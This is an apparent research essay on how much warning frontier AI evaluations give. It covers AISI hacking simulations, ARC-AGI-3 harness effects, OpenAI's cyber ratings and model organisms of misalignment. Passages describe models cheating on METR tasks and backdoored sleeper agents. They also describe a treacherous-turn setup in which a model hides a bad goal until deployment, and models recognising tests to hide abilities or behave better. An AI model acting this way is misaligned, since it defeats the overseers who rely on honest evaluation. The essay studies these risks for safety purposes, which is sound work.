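Such small probabilities are hard to measure. To know a probability of 0.1% to within about 10%, a developer needs around 100 successes, which takes about 100,000 attempts. If it measured with that precision at the start and halfway through, the forecast would have a standard error of about 140 units. That would be precise enough to be useful, but 100,000 attempts at a task that takes an agent several hours would be extremely expensive.

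Calculating the probability directly, as Jones and colleagues did, is practical only for short outputs. For a long plan, researchers might be able to measure the probability of a revealing first step instead. That would work only if the step usually led to the rest of the plan.

In real training, developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts, which the formula doesn't account for. At a success rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten batches of 100 attempts would contain no success, and this simple learner would learn nothing from them, so when the jump came would depend partly on luck. Some training methods divide each update by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the same two-action problem, the jump would then come after about 60 units, and 1/√q, rather than 1/q, would fall in a straight line.

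Longer tasks change the curve too. Suppose a task has ten separate choices, the model starts with a 50% chance of getting each one right, and it earns a reward only if all ten are right. Its chance of success again starts at about 0.1%. It reaches 10% after about 540 units and 90% after about 690, so the rise is more gradual than with a single choice. Extending the initial trend in 1/q would predict a jump at about 410, which is too early.

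Developers can make progress more gradual by rewarding partial success or starting with easier tasks. In language models, training on one task may also improve performance on another. A dangerous ability could therefore appear earlier than past trends would predict, even if nobody rewards it directly.

Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, as a possible example of emergent ability. It sometimes corrects itself in the middle of an answer, and its developers call these corrections "aha moments". They happen within a single answer, so they don't show that the habit of self-correction appeared suddenly during training. A direct test would track the probability of a chosen behaviour across many training runs with different seeds, starting before its first observed success, and check whether 1/q or some other measure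 had predicted when the behaviour would become common.

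## How much notice frontier evaluations have given

Companies and government institutes tested frontier systems many times in 2025 and 2026, so we can check how much notice ordinary tests gave. The most useful records are a British institute's cyberattack tests, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and OpenAI's ratings of the hacking risk its own models pose.

### Halfway through a simulated attack

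The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

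Every model before Mythos Preview completed zero attacks, but counting the steps completed showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

The average step count can also mislead, though, because it doesn't show where attempts fail. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged only about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. If all the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model averaging 16 steps should finish about 22% of the time, and Opus 4.6 would have had a 91% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. This is weak evidence because there were so few attempts, but it suggests that there is a hard stretch somewhere past the middle, and that a model that gets through it can often do the rest. Testers could check this by starting some attempts beyond the point where models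 usually get stuck.

Giving today's model far more computation than usual may also show in advance some of what a better model will do with the usual amount. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and a second one. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation a model used during an attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

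*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's later tests of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but it came without a new release, so an alarm that compared only releases would have missed it.

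Neither simulation had defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. The tests gave notice of the ability to attack small, badly protected networks once someone had provided access.

### Whether the trend held, steepened or ran out of test

AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons much as METR does, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models from late 2024 onward. It then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose horizons were well above both trends.

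AISI says that its curve is not a prediction, but anyone planning defences would have been tempted to use it as one. A horizon that doubles every eight months is 2.8 times as long after a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months is 5.9 times as long. AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Such a check can show that no single past result drives the trend, but later models could still depart from it.

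AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time on software tasks has been 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. Mythos Preview was therefore close to the trend in software, although it was well above the trend in hacking. So a steady trend in one field is poor evidence that a related but more dangerous skill is growing at its usual pace.

AISI doesn't know whether the hacking results are a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks are no longer hard enough to tell. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. The results show that both models are above the earlier trends, but not by how much. A different set of six tasks might also have given a lower estimate.

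AISI can calculate a horizon for these models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million in the network simulations. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for the method to work. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the results understate what the new models can do.

Two rival companies reached a similar level at about the same time, so a lucky training run at one of them is a poor explanation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is some evidence that both models were below the danger threshold, but it is little help in judging how quickly they reached that level.

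Over a longer period, evaluations seem to have given more notice. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. During that year, people could see weaker models succeed at some of the challenges, even if they misjudged how fast the success rate would keep rising.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. At least two people out of ten solved each game the first time they saw it. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

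The table gives later scores on the same unpublished games, in order of the models' release. The scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

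| Model | Developer | Score on the standard setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change", which seems fair compared with OpenAI's previous model. But Opus 5 had scored 30% on 24 July, about six weeks before Astra's result in September, so the field as a whole passed through intermediate scores. The rise was very fast, and because the models belonged to two companies, neither company could have run experiments on all of them.

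The scoring could have hidden earlier progress. For each level of a game, a model's score is the square of its efficiency,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that finished the first level of every such game, using 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline, would score 0.5%, although it had finished a fifth of all the levels.

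In practice, this probably hid less than was mathematically possible. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. The low scores must therefore have come mostly from models that never understood the games. According to ARC Prize, understanding a particular game is closer to all-or-nothing than the efficiency score assumes, and the average score rises as models understand more games.

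The standard setup also changed slightly. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the prompt to invite models to carry useful notes forward from turn to turn. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Some of the later improvement may be due to the new prompt.

Models may also have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* says this probably happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on those versions, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The new games are harder to prepare for because most are private and deliberately differ from the public ones, but that does not rule out training on similar games.

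### The same model with a better memory

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it the grid, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing memory.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in July. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

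Both sides have a point. On the same standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, which shows how much the model itself improved. Switching Astra to the second harness added 37 points, which shows how much came from elicitation. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so attributed both gains to the new model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake.

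A fairer comparison would use the second harness for both models. If that harness had tripled Sol's score on the unpublished games, as OpenAI's version did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%. Astra's score would still have been more than four times as high, but the change would have looked less like a jump from almost nothing to a perfect score.

Better elicitation also gave an early hint of what was coming. In March, Opus 4.6 scored zero on one of the public games without a harness, and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around three other games. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness, and ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses are a poor measure of general ability. The 97.1% was still valuable as advance warning, because it showed that a model with an official score of half a percent could already play at least one of the games almost perfectly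 with the right support.

*ARC-AGI-3* also predicted that developers would build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own products, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning. Astra's near-perfect score, achieved with memory tools that OpenAI supplies to its customers, fits that prediction. If the pattern is common, testers can learn something about next year's models by giving this year's models the most helpful tools they can find.

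An attacker would use the best harness available, so tests for dangerous capabilities should too. That makes results hard to compare over time, because the harness improves along with the model. AISI's solution is to use a tight limit when measuring the trend and a generous one in the network simulations. This seems sensible, as long as nobody treats the results under the tight limit as an estimate of what a model can do.

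### How OpenAI's hacking ratings changed

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can either turn previously unknown flaws into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, so it had known for more than two years which capabilities to look for.

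OpenAI anticipated the High rating. Models' scores on its capture-the-flag challenges, in which they break into a system to retrieve hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published on 18 November, rated that model below High but said OpenAI expected others to cross the threshold in the near future. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High.

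The forecast came true on 5 February 2026, eleven weeks after the first of these statements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that serve as "canary thresholds". They cover finding and exploiting flaws, running a complete attack, and doing so consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached High capability, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

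The rating changed abruptly, but at least some of the scores behind it didn't. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three successes if each model attempted the 34 challenges three times. The two models scored the same on the capture-the-flag challenges. A jump from one rating to the next can therefore reflect a very small change in ability, and the precautionary rule rightly makes that more likely.

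OpenAI gave much less notice of the Critical rating. In June, it rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical and reported that Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not assembled them into a complete working attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found, so Sol had not reached a new threshold.

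On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. By 1 September, it was sure of the rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts had seen the model build an attack on a well-protected browser that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

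The abilities needed for a complete attack seem to have appeared in stages. Sol could produce parts of one, and the next model could combine them. In hindsight the parts were a warning, but nobody could tell from them that a complete attack was only weeks away. Someone reading Irregular's comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5 might even have thought progress had paused.

The amount of notice depended on who needed it. The public had 25 days between the August announcement and the confirmed rating, and Astra was still unreleased. OpenAI lengthened the time before release by delaying parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. But the model already existed inside the company when the warning came. Employees had been using it under weaker security rules, since OpenAI had to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet the new ones. The warning came too late for OpenAI to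 have the stricter rules in place first against the risks of a model acting on its own during development.

### When the best score is 100%

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to nearly perfect in about six months, though the two scores came from different harnesses. When scores are near the top of a test, differences between models become impossible to see. With OpenAI's memory tools, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% whether it used no extra reasoning or a great deal. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings.

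Hacking tests have had the same problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it collected 20 newer flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. AISI plans to add active defenders and monitoring to its simulated networks, because undefended networks can no longer distinguish between the best models.

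Until harder tests are ready, evaluators have to rely on other evidence. METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated in some of its attempts. When METR discarded those attempts, the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well have been right, but METR could not have learned from the trend whether Sol had departed from it.

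## The case for studying dangerous capabilities before they are dangerous

However much warning developers get, they can learn which safeguards work only if researchers can test them on a system that already goes wrong in the relevant way but is still too weak to do much harm. Whether researchers will have such a system depends largely on how capable AI systems are when their alignment first fails.

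### Where alignment first fails

An argument from 2022 compares the possibilities. In it, Soares's term "sharp left turn" refers more broadly to any point at which a system becomes capable enough to exploit flaws in its alignment.

If alignment first fails in weak systems, researchers will see it fail many times in models that can't do serious damage. They can work out why a model starts to deceive its developers and try different remedies. If alignment first fails in systems much better than people at research, those systems can help solve the problem while they are still aligned. The worst case is that it first fails at roughly human level, because systems would already be dangerous and researchers would have neither harmless failures to learn from nor superhuman help.

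"Human level" is only a rough label here, because what matters is the order in which systems reach certain levels of capability. Suppose systems become dangerous at level D, their alignment first fails at level F, and they become able to do alignment research better than people at level R. The worst case is then

D < F < R

A system in this range might plan well enough to make and spread a known pathogen using published information, without being able to make discoveries of its own.

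The range would disappear if systems became superhuman researchers before they became dangerous. Developers might be able to narrow it by improving a system's research skills while keeping it bad at, say, influencing people. Human skills vary in this way, and perhaps models' skills can too. However, scale tends to improve many skills together, and a good enough researcher could learn the missing ones. Researchers can also try to lower F by putting weak models in situations that make alignment failures more likely.

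The argument is more convincing about weak systems than about strong ones. Before relying on a superhuman researcher, people would need to know that its alignment hadn't already failed, and such a system could be very good at hiding that failure.

### What early study depends on

Studying weak systems helps only if dangerous abilities have weaker forms that are not yet dangerous, those forms resemble the full ability, and what researchers learn from them still applies later. These conditions can fail separately, as in Soares's story, where only the last one fails.

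Long-horizon planning seems to have weak forms. In the grid-world tests, the best models found most short plans but few long ones. Nobody knows whether a system that can plan for months will make the same kinds of mistakes as one that loses track after 30 moves.

Early study can be worthwhile even without confidence that change will be gradual. If there is only a one-in-four chance that a dangerous ability has a weak form worth studying, the research is still justified if its benefits in that case would be more than four times its cost. A careful search that finds no weak form is also useful, because it is some evidence that the ability could arrive with little warning.

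But besides costing money, the research might lead a developer to treat good results on weak models as proof that stronger ones will be safe, and so to build them faster. If alignment then failed abruptly, the research would have made things worse. Someone who expects jumps therefore has good reason to support the research while opposing any plan to relax other precautions because of it.

### Producing failures on purpose

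Biologists learn about human disease from mice and fruit flies. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a similar approach for AI in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Here, a model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful property so they can study it.

Their main reason was that a model that is very good at deception will evade tests for deception. Researchers should therefore start with models they have made deceptive themselves, so that they know the deception is there. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) makes the related point that when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about it and can't easily rule out other influences.

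Hubinger and colleagues thought the most worrying failures had not yet appeared, partly because they require several abilities at once. These include situational awareness, such as a model's knowledge of whether it is being trained or used, and reasoning about how to deceive. They proposed producing each part of a failure separately, supplying whatever the model lacked, and combining the parts later.

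One proposed experiment tests whether a model can carry out a treacherous turn. Researchers give a model a bad goal, such as telling users that it hates them, but train it to give helpful, harmless and honest answers. They label every training conversation as training, and tell the model that a different label will mark real use. The model also has a private scratchpad that the researchers can read but that isn't scored in training. After training, the researchers switch the label and see whether the model returns to the bad goal. If it does, they repeat the experiment with less help, perhaps leaving the model to guess from the conversation whether it is still in training.

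Researchers can roughly judge how far away a failure is by how much help a model needs to produce it. At first, a model may misbehave only when researchers train or instruct it to. Later models may do so in a training setup that makes the failure likely, then under ordinary training, and finally even when developers train against it. If one generation needs explicit instructions and the next needs only a setup that encourages the failure, the failure is closer, even if neither generation shows it in normal use.

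The sycophancy experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* gives the model a fairly light push toward sycophancy. In every training example, the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model may then confirm wrong answers too, although nothing in its training data was false.

The proposal argued that the research would be useful whether or not it succeeded. If researchers struggled to produce these failures, alignment would look easier than they had feared, and if they succeeded, they would have evidence of the risk and models on which to test remedies. This is mostly right, but researchers might fail to produce a treacherous turn simply because their model was too weak or their setup was poor.

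In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues followed the proposal with *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. They tested for the behaviour both with and without the trigger. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends this check for model organisms in general, because a model may have learned to misbehave all the time.

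### When bad code leads to threats

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, it said it was willing to kill people, though nothing in the training data had suggested this. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a change in how a model tends to behave, not a new capability, so we can't learn much about planning from it. But researchers can use it to test whether a failure seen in a large model has a weaker form in small ones.

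In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, so they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Both completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote of ending the friendship after training on secure code, and of threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

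The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein tried two seeds on each of 12 open models, and only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with only one. Someone who had used this training data to look for a weak form of the effect in small models would probably have found nothing.

Other training data can produce the failure in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results by Chua and colleagues for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. Training on insecure code never made it broadly misaligned, but training on medical data did so at a rate of about 42%. The 8-billion-parameter version reached at most 9% on the medical data. A failure can therefore seem to have a size threshold because researchers chose a weak way of producing it, much as an ability can seem absent until someone fine-tunes the model.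 The result supports measuring how strong an intervention is needed to produce a failure, though choosing the right intervention may take some luck.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the insecure and secure copies were about equally well aligned until step 8 of 40. By then the insecure copy had learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then got worse quickly. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint without a significant difference in alignment.

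A developer that tested only the finished model would find the misalignment but would not learn that a nearly finished version had appeared safe. That version showed no significant difference, but it may still have had a small one that the test was not sensitive enough to detect.

### A transition that didn't repeat

In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a simple experimental setup and reported a sharp transition inside the model during fine-tuning. If a transition like this reliably came before the misbehaviour, developers could watch for it.

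Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. Every few steps, they measured how sharply the changes to the model's weights were changing direction.

The risky advice did make the model misaligned. In the first round of risky training, the direction of the weight changes turned abruptly at about step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers. Later rounds had many smaller turns and no comparable transition. The experiment used one base model and mostly one kind of advice, so it doesn't prove that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own setup. But a warning sign that depends on the details of the setup is of little use to a developer training a different model.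 Howe found the same problem with a precursor of copying.

Rao and colleagues nearly concluded that 40 examples of safe advice could permanently cure their misaligned model, because the examples seemed to work and further risky training failed to make it misaligned again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. A developer that trusted the original result might have thought that a few safe examples were a lasting cure.

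### Will the lessons carry over?

A model organism can also be too easy to understand. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compared each organism's internal states with those of the original model while both processed unrelated text. The differences usually revealed what researchers had trained the organism to do. Normal training has many aims and would probably leave much weaker traces, so a method that detects every organism might still miss a failure that arose naturally.

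In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military topics came up. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' internal states.

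How hard a quirk was to find depended on how the model had been trained to have it. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's ordinary training instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder still when the model learned them by imitating another model's answers. No training method consistently made detection easiest across quirks and tools. A detection rate measured on one kind of model organism is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another kind, and presumably to the rate on natural failures.

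Damage from training can mislead researchers in the opposite direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace describe two organisms in which the cake-baking quirk was equally strong. One could hold an ordinary conversation, while the other repeated itself. In a set of 80 organisms trained to follow hidden decision rules, the original versions scored 14% lower than the undamaged model on conversation. The researchers then retrained them in a less damaging way. One tool for reading internal states tended to improve most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage had apparently made the tool look worse than it was.

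Eleven earlier studies in the review reported how often the organism showed the intended behaviour, but none fully reported whether it could still hold a good conversation. Four reported something close to this.

There is no agreed way to make organisms more realistic. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Wang and colleagues warn against adding chat data without checking its effects, and suggest averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

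W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the organism's. The model has none of the trained behaviour at q = 0 and all of it at q = 1. Wang and colleagues use this to reduce damage, but researchers could also use it to produce a series of models in which the same behaviour gradually gets stronger. They could then develop a detector at, for example, q = 0.3 and check whether it still worked at q = 1.

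That would test whether lessons carry over when a behaviour becomes stronger, but not when the model becomes more intelligent. To test the latter, researchers could develop a safeguard on one generation of models and try it unchanged on the next, while both are still below the danger threshold. If safeguards repeatedly failed on the next generation, developers would have good reason to distrust the last one they tested before the threshold. A long series of successes would be encouraging, though a sharp left turn could still make the next safeguard fail.

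Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the objection that induced failures may differ from natural ones. They recommended producing the same failure in several ways and trusting only conclusions that hold for every method. The 2026 results strengthen the case for this advice, but they also show that many conclusions would fail this test.

### If the system recognises the test

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, lists changing behaviour during evaluations as one of the warning signs already documented in AI systems. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in normal use.

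Reading the model's written reasoning may not solve this. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington policy institute, warns that future models may leave things out of their reasoning or disguise it. It adds that short tests may miss behaviour that appears only when a model has tools, conflicting instructions or a long-term goal. Longer tests would help, but they might give a model more opportunities to detect that the situation is artificial.

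Hubinger and colleagues replied that models would probably be bad at deception before they were good at it. They suggested testing a series of checkpoints from one large training run to catch deception while the model was still bad at it. This is sensible, but it assumes that deception develops gradually, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that. They also argued that a deceptive model would find it hard to avoid becoming a model organism, because it would have to influence its own fine-tuning through its answers. This argument depends less on gradual change, although it too is weaker for very capable models.

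Researchers who build a model organism know what behavior they planted in it, so they can measure how often a test detects that behavior. If a test misses planted deception half the time, a clean result on an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

Michael Cohen and colleagues made a stronger version of the objection in *Science* in 2024, arguing that tests of capable long-term planners may be either unsafe or uninformative. If a test gives such a system a real opportunity to do harm, the system may take it. If the opportunity is fake and the system can tell, it may behave well and wait for a real one.

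Some researchers have hoped to avoid this dilemma by testing systems in simulated worlds. A system that had never learned about computers, laboratories or the internet would be unlikely to work out that it was being tested. But developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing that covers all of these subjects. A system that understood its situation might also persuade or bribe an employee to let it out. Teaching a system much less might make the simulation safer, but the results would then apply to a different kind of system from the ones that companies sell.

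The dilemma depends on how capable the system is. Researchers can run tests that are both safe and informative on a model that can't tell a test from real use, or can't do much harm when it misbehaves. Cohen and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to do the research early, and not to expect the same tests to work later, when a developer would most want to rely on them.

### The risk of creating what researchers study

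Research on dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. One critic compared deliberately building misaligned models to setting off nuclear bombs in order to prepare for their spread.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues replied that the best models of the time couldn't cause serious harm and still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and operate independently. They planned to fine-tune existing models rather than train larger ones, and didn't expect fine-tuning to add much ability. The risk would also be lowest if researchers used the smallest model that could show a given failure and didn't release the resulting model.

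The advice about small models is still good, but the claim about the best models is out of date. OpenAI's Astra can break out of a well-protected browser, so a deliberately misaligned version of it would be a serious hazard even inside the company. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code produced the failure consistently only in some of the largest models, which makes it harder to choose a model to study. To study the failure safely, researchers may first have to find training data that produces it in smaller models.

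The reply also works better for bad behaviour than for planning. A method for producing a model that threatens people has little commercial value because few companies want one, whereas almost every company wants a model that can plan over longer periods. If a researcher finds that a search procedure or better memory makes a weak model plan like a much stronger one, the finding gives valuable advance warning but also shows companies how to build a better product. The warning may still be worth having, especially if developers would soon have found the method anyway. Researchers can reduce the harm by publishing the size of the improvement and giving the method only to people who need it for safety work.

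### What the research needs

In almost all these experiments, testing a single training run only at the end could have misled researchers. Training one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code caused significant misalignment with only one of two seeds. The timing also varied by seed in Qwen3-235B, which showed no significant misalignment through step 24 with one seed but only through step 12 with another. Researchers could detect this difference only by testing frequent checkpoints.

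Researchers also need comparison runs in which the ability or failure can't form, because an alarm may respond to training in general, as some of Howe's did. The copies that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on secure code served a similar purpose. The comparison has to match closely, since a difference in the length of answers was enough to create a false result for Rao and colleagues.

The choice of questions also affects the measured rate. Eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Researchers should give credit for partial success, and when success is still too rare to observe, they should measure its probability or the probability of a first step that points to it.

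A test also needs strong elicitation, meaning a serious attempt to draw out whatever the model can do. Wang, Bau and Wallace give an example of a training method getting in the way. Some organisms had learned to announce whether to buy a car with a single "yes" or "no". They were following a hidden rule, but when asked to explain they gave no reason, so a tester who relied on their explanations would have learned nothing about the rule.

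Most of this requires access that outsiders don't have. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o, but Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get intermediate checkpoints. They could only repeat the training with smaller updates. At 3% of the usual learning rate, most of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept nearly all of its coding performance. But they couldn't find out when the misalignment began, which they had been able to do with the open models. Outside researchers studying long-horizon planning would need at least the checkpoints, the ability to fine-tune them, and enough compute to repeat the smaller runs.

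### How much notice a margin gives

All of this takes time, so developers need a safety margin, a level well below the danger threshold at which they start to act. If an ability grows by doubling, the notice is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers can first detect it at a fraction f of the danger threshold, and it doubles every T months. Then

notice = T·log₂(1/f)

An ability visible at one eighth of the threshold has to double three times to reach it. That gives 12 months of notice if it doubles every four months, and six months if it doubles every two.

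| Ability first visible at | Notice if it doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one half of the threshold | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| one eighth | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| one thirty-second | 40 months | 20 months | 10 months |

The doubling time is uncertain and may change along the way. AISI revised its estimate for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, which would cut the notice a developer has at one eighth of the threshold from 24 months to 14. The threshold is uncertain too. If a system becomes dangerous at half the level a developer assumed, the developer loses one doubling time of notice.

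The time between tests also has to come out of the notice. With tests every three months, a developer can count on only nine of the 12 months, or three of the six. To guarantee m months for preparing safeguards with tests every s months, it has to start acting when the ability reaches

2^(−(m + s)/T)

of the danger threshold. Suppose the safeguards take six months and tests come every three. At four months per doubling, the developer has to act at 21% of the threshold. At two months per doubling, it has to act at about 4%. In that second case, an ability that becomes visible only at one eighth, or 12.5%, would appear too late.

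Forecasts from fine-tuned weak models sometimes reached less than one doubling of computation ahead, so a developer relying on them would have to run the tests more than once per doubling.

Some policies, such as the one OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, call for action when developers are uncertain whether a model has a dangerous ability, instead of at a fixed fraction. This creates a margin, but nobody can tell how many months it provides without knowing how quickly the ability is growing and how early the tests would make developers uncertain.

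Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect AI systems to escape human control gradually, and propose warning levels from 0 to 5, based largely on incidents. At level 1, worrying behaviour has appeared only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 includes measurable harm. The scale could help governments notice a pattern across many companies. It would give little warning of an ability that first appeared in an unreleased model, because there would be no public incidents.

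More sensitive tests are the most attractive way to gain time, because they don't require anyone to slow down. If better elicitation revealed an ability at one thirty-second of the danger threshold instead of one eighth, the developer would gain two doublings, or eight months if the ability doubles every four months. If no such test exists and safeguards can't be ready sooner, the developer can get the time it needs only by delaying the next model.
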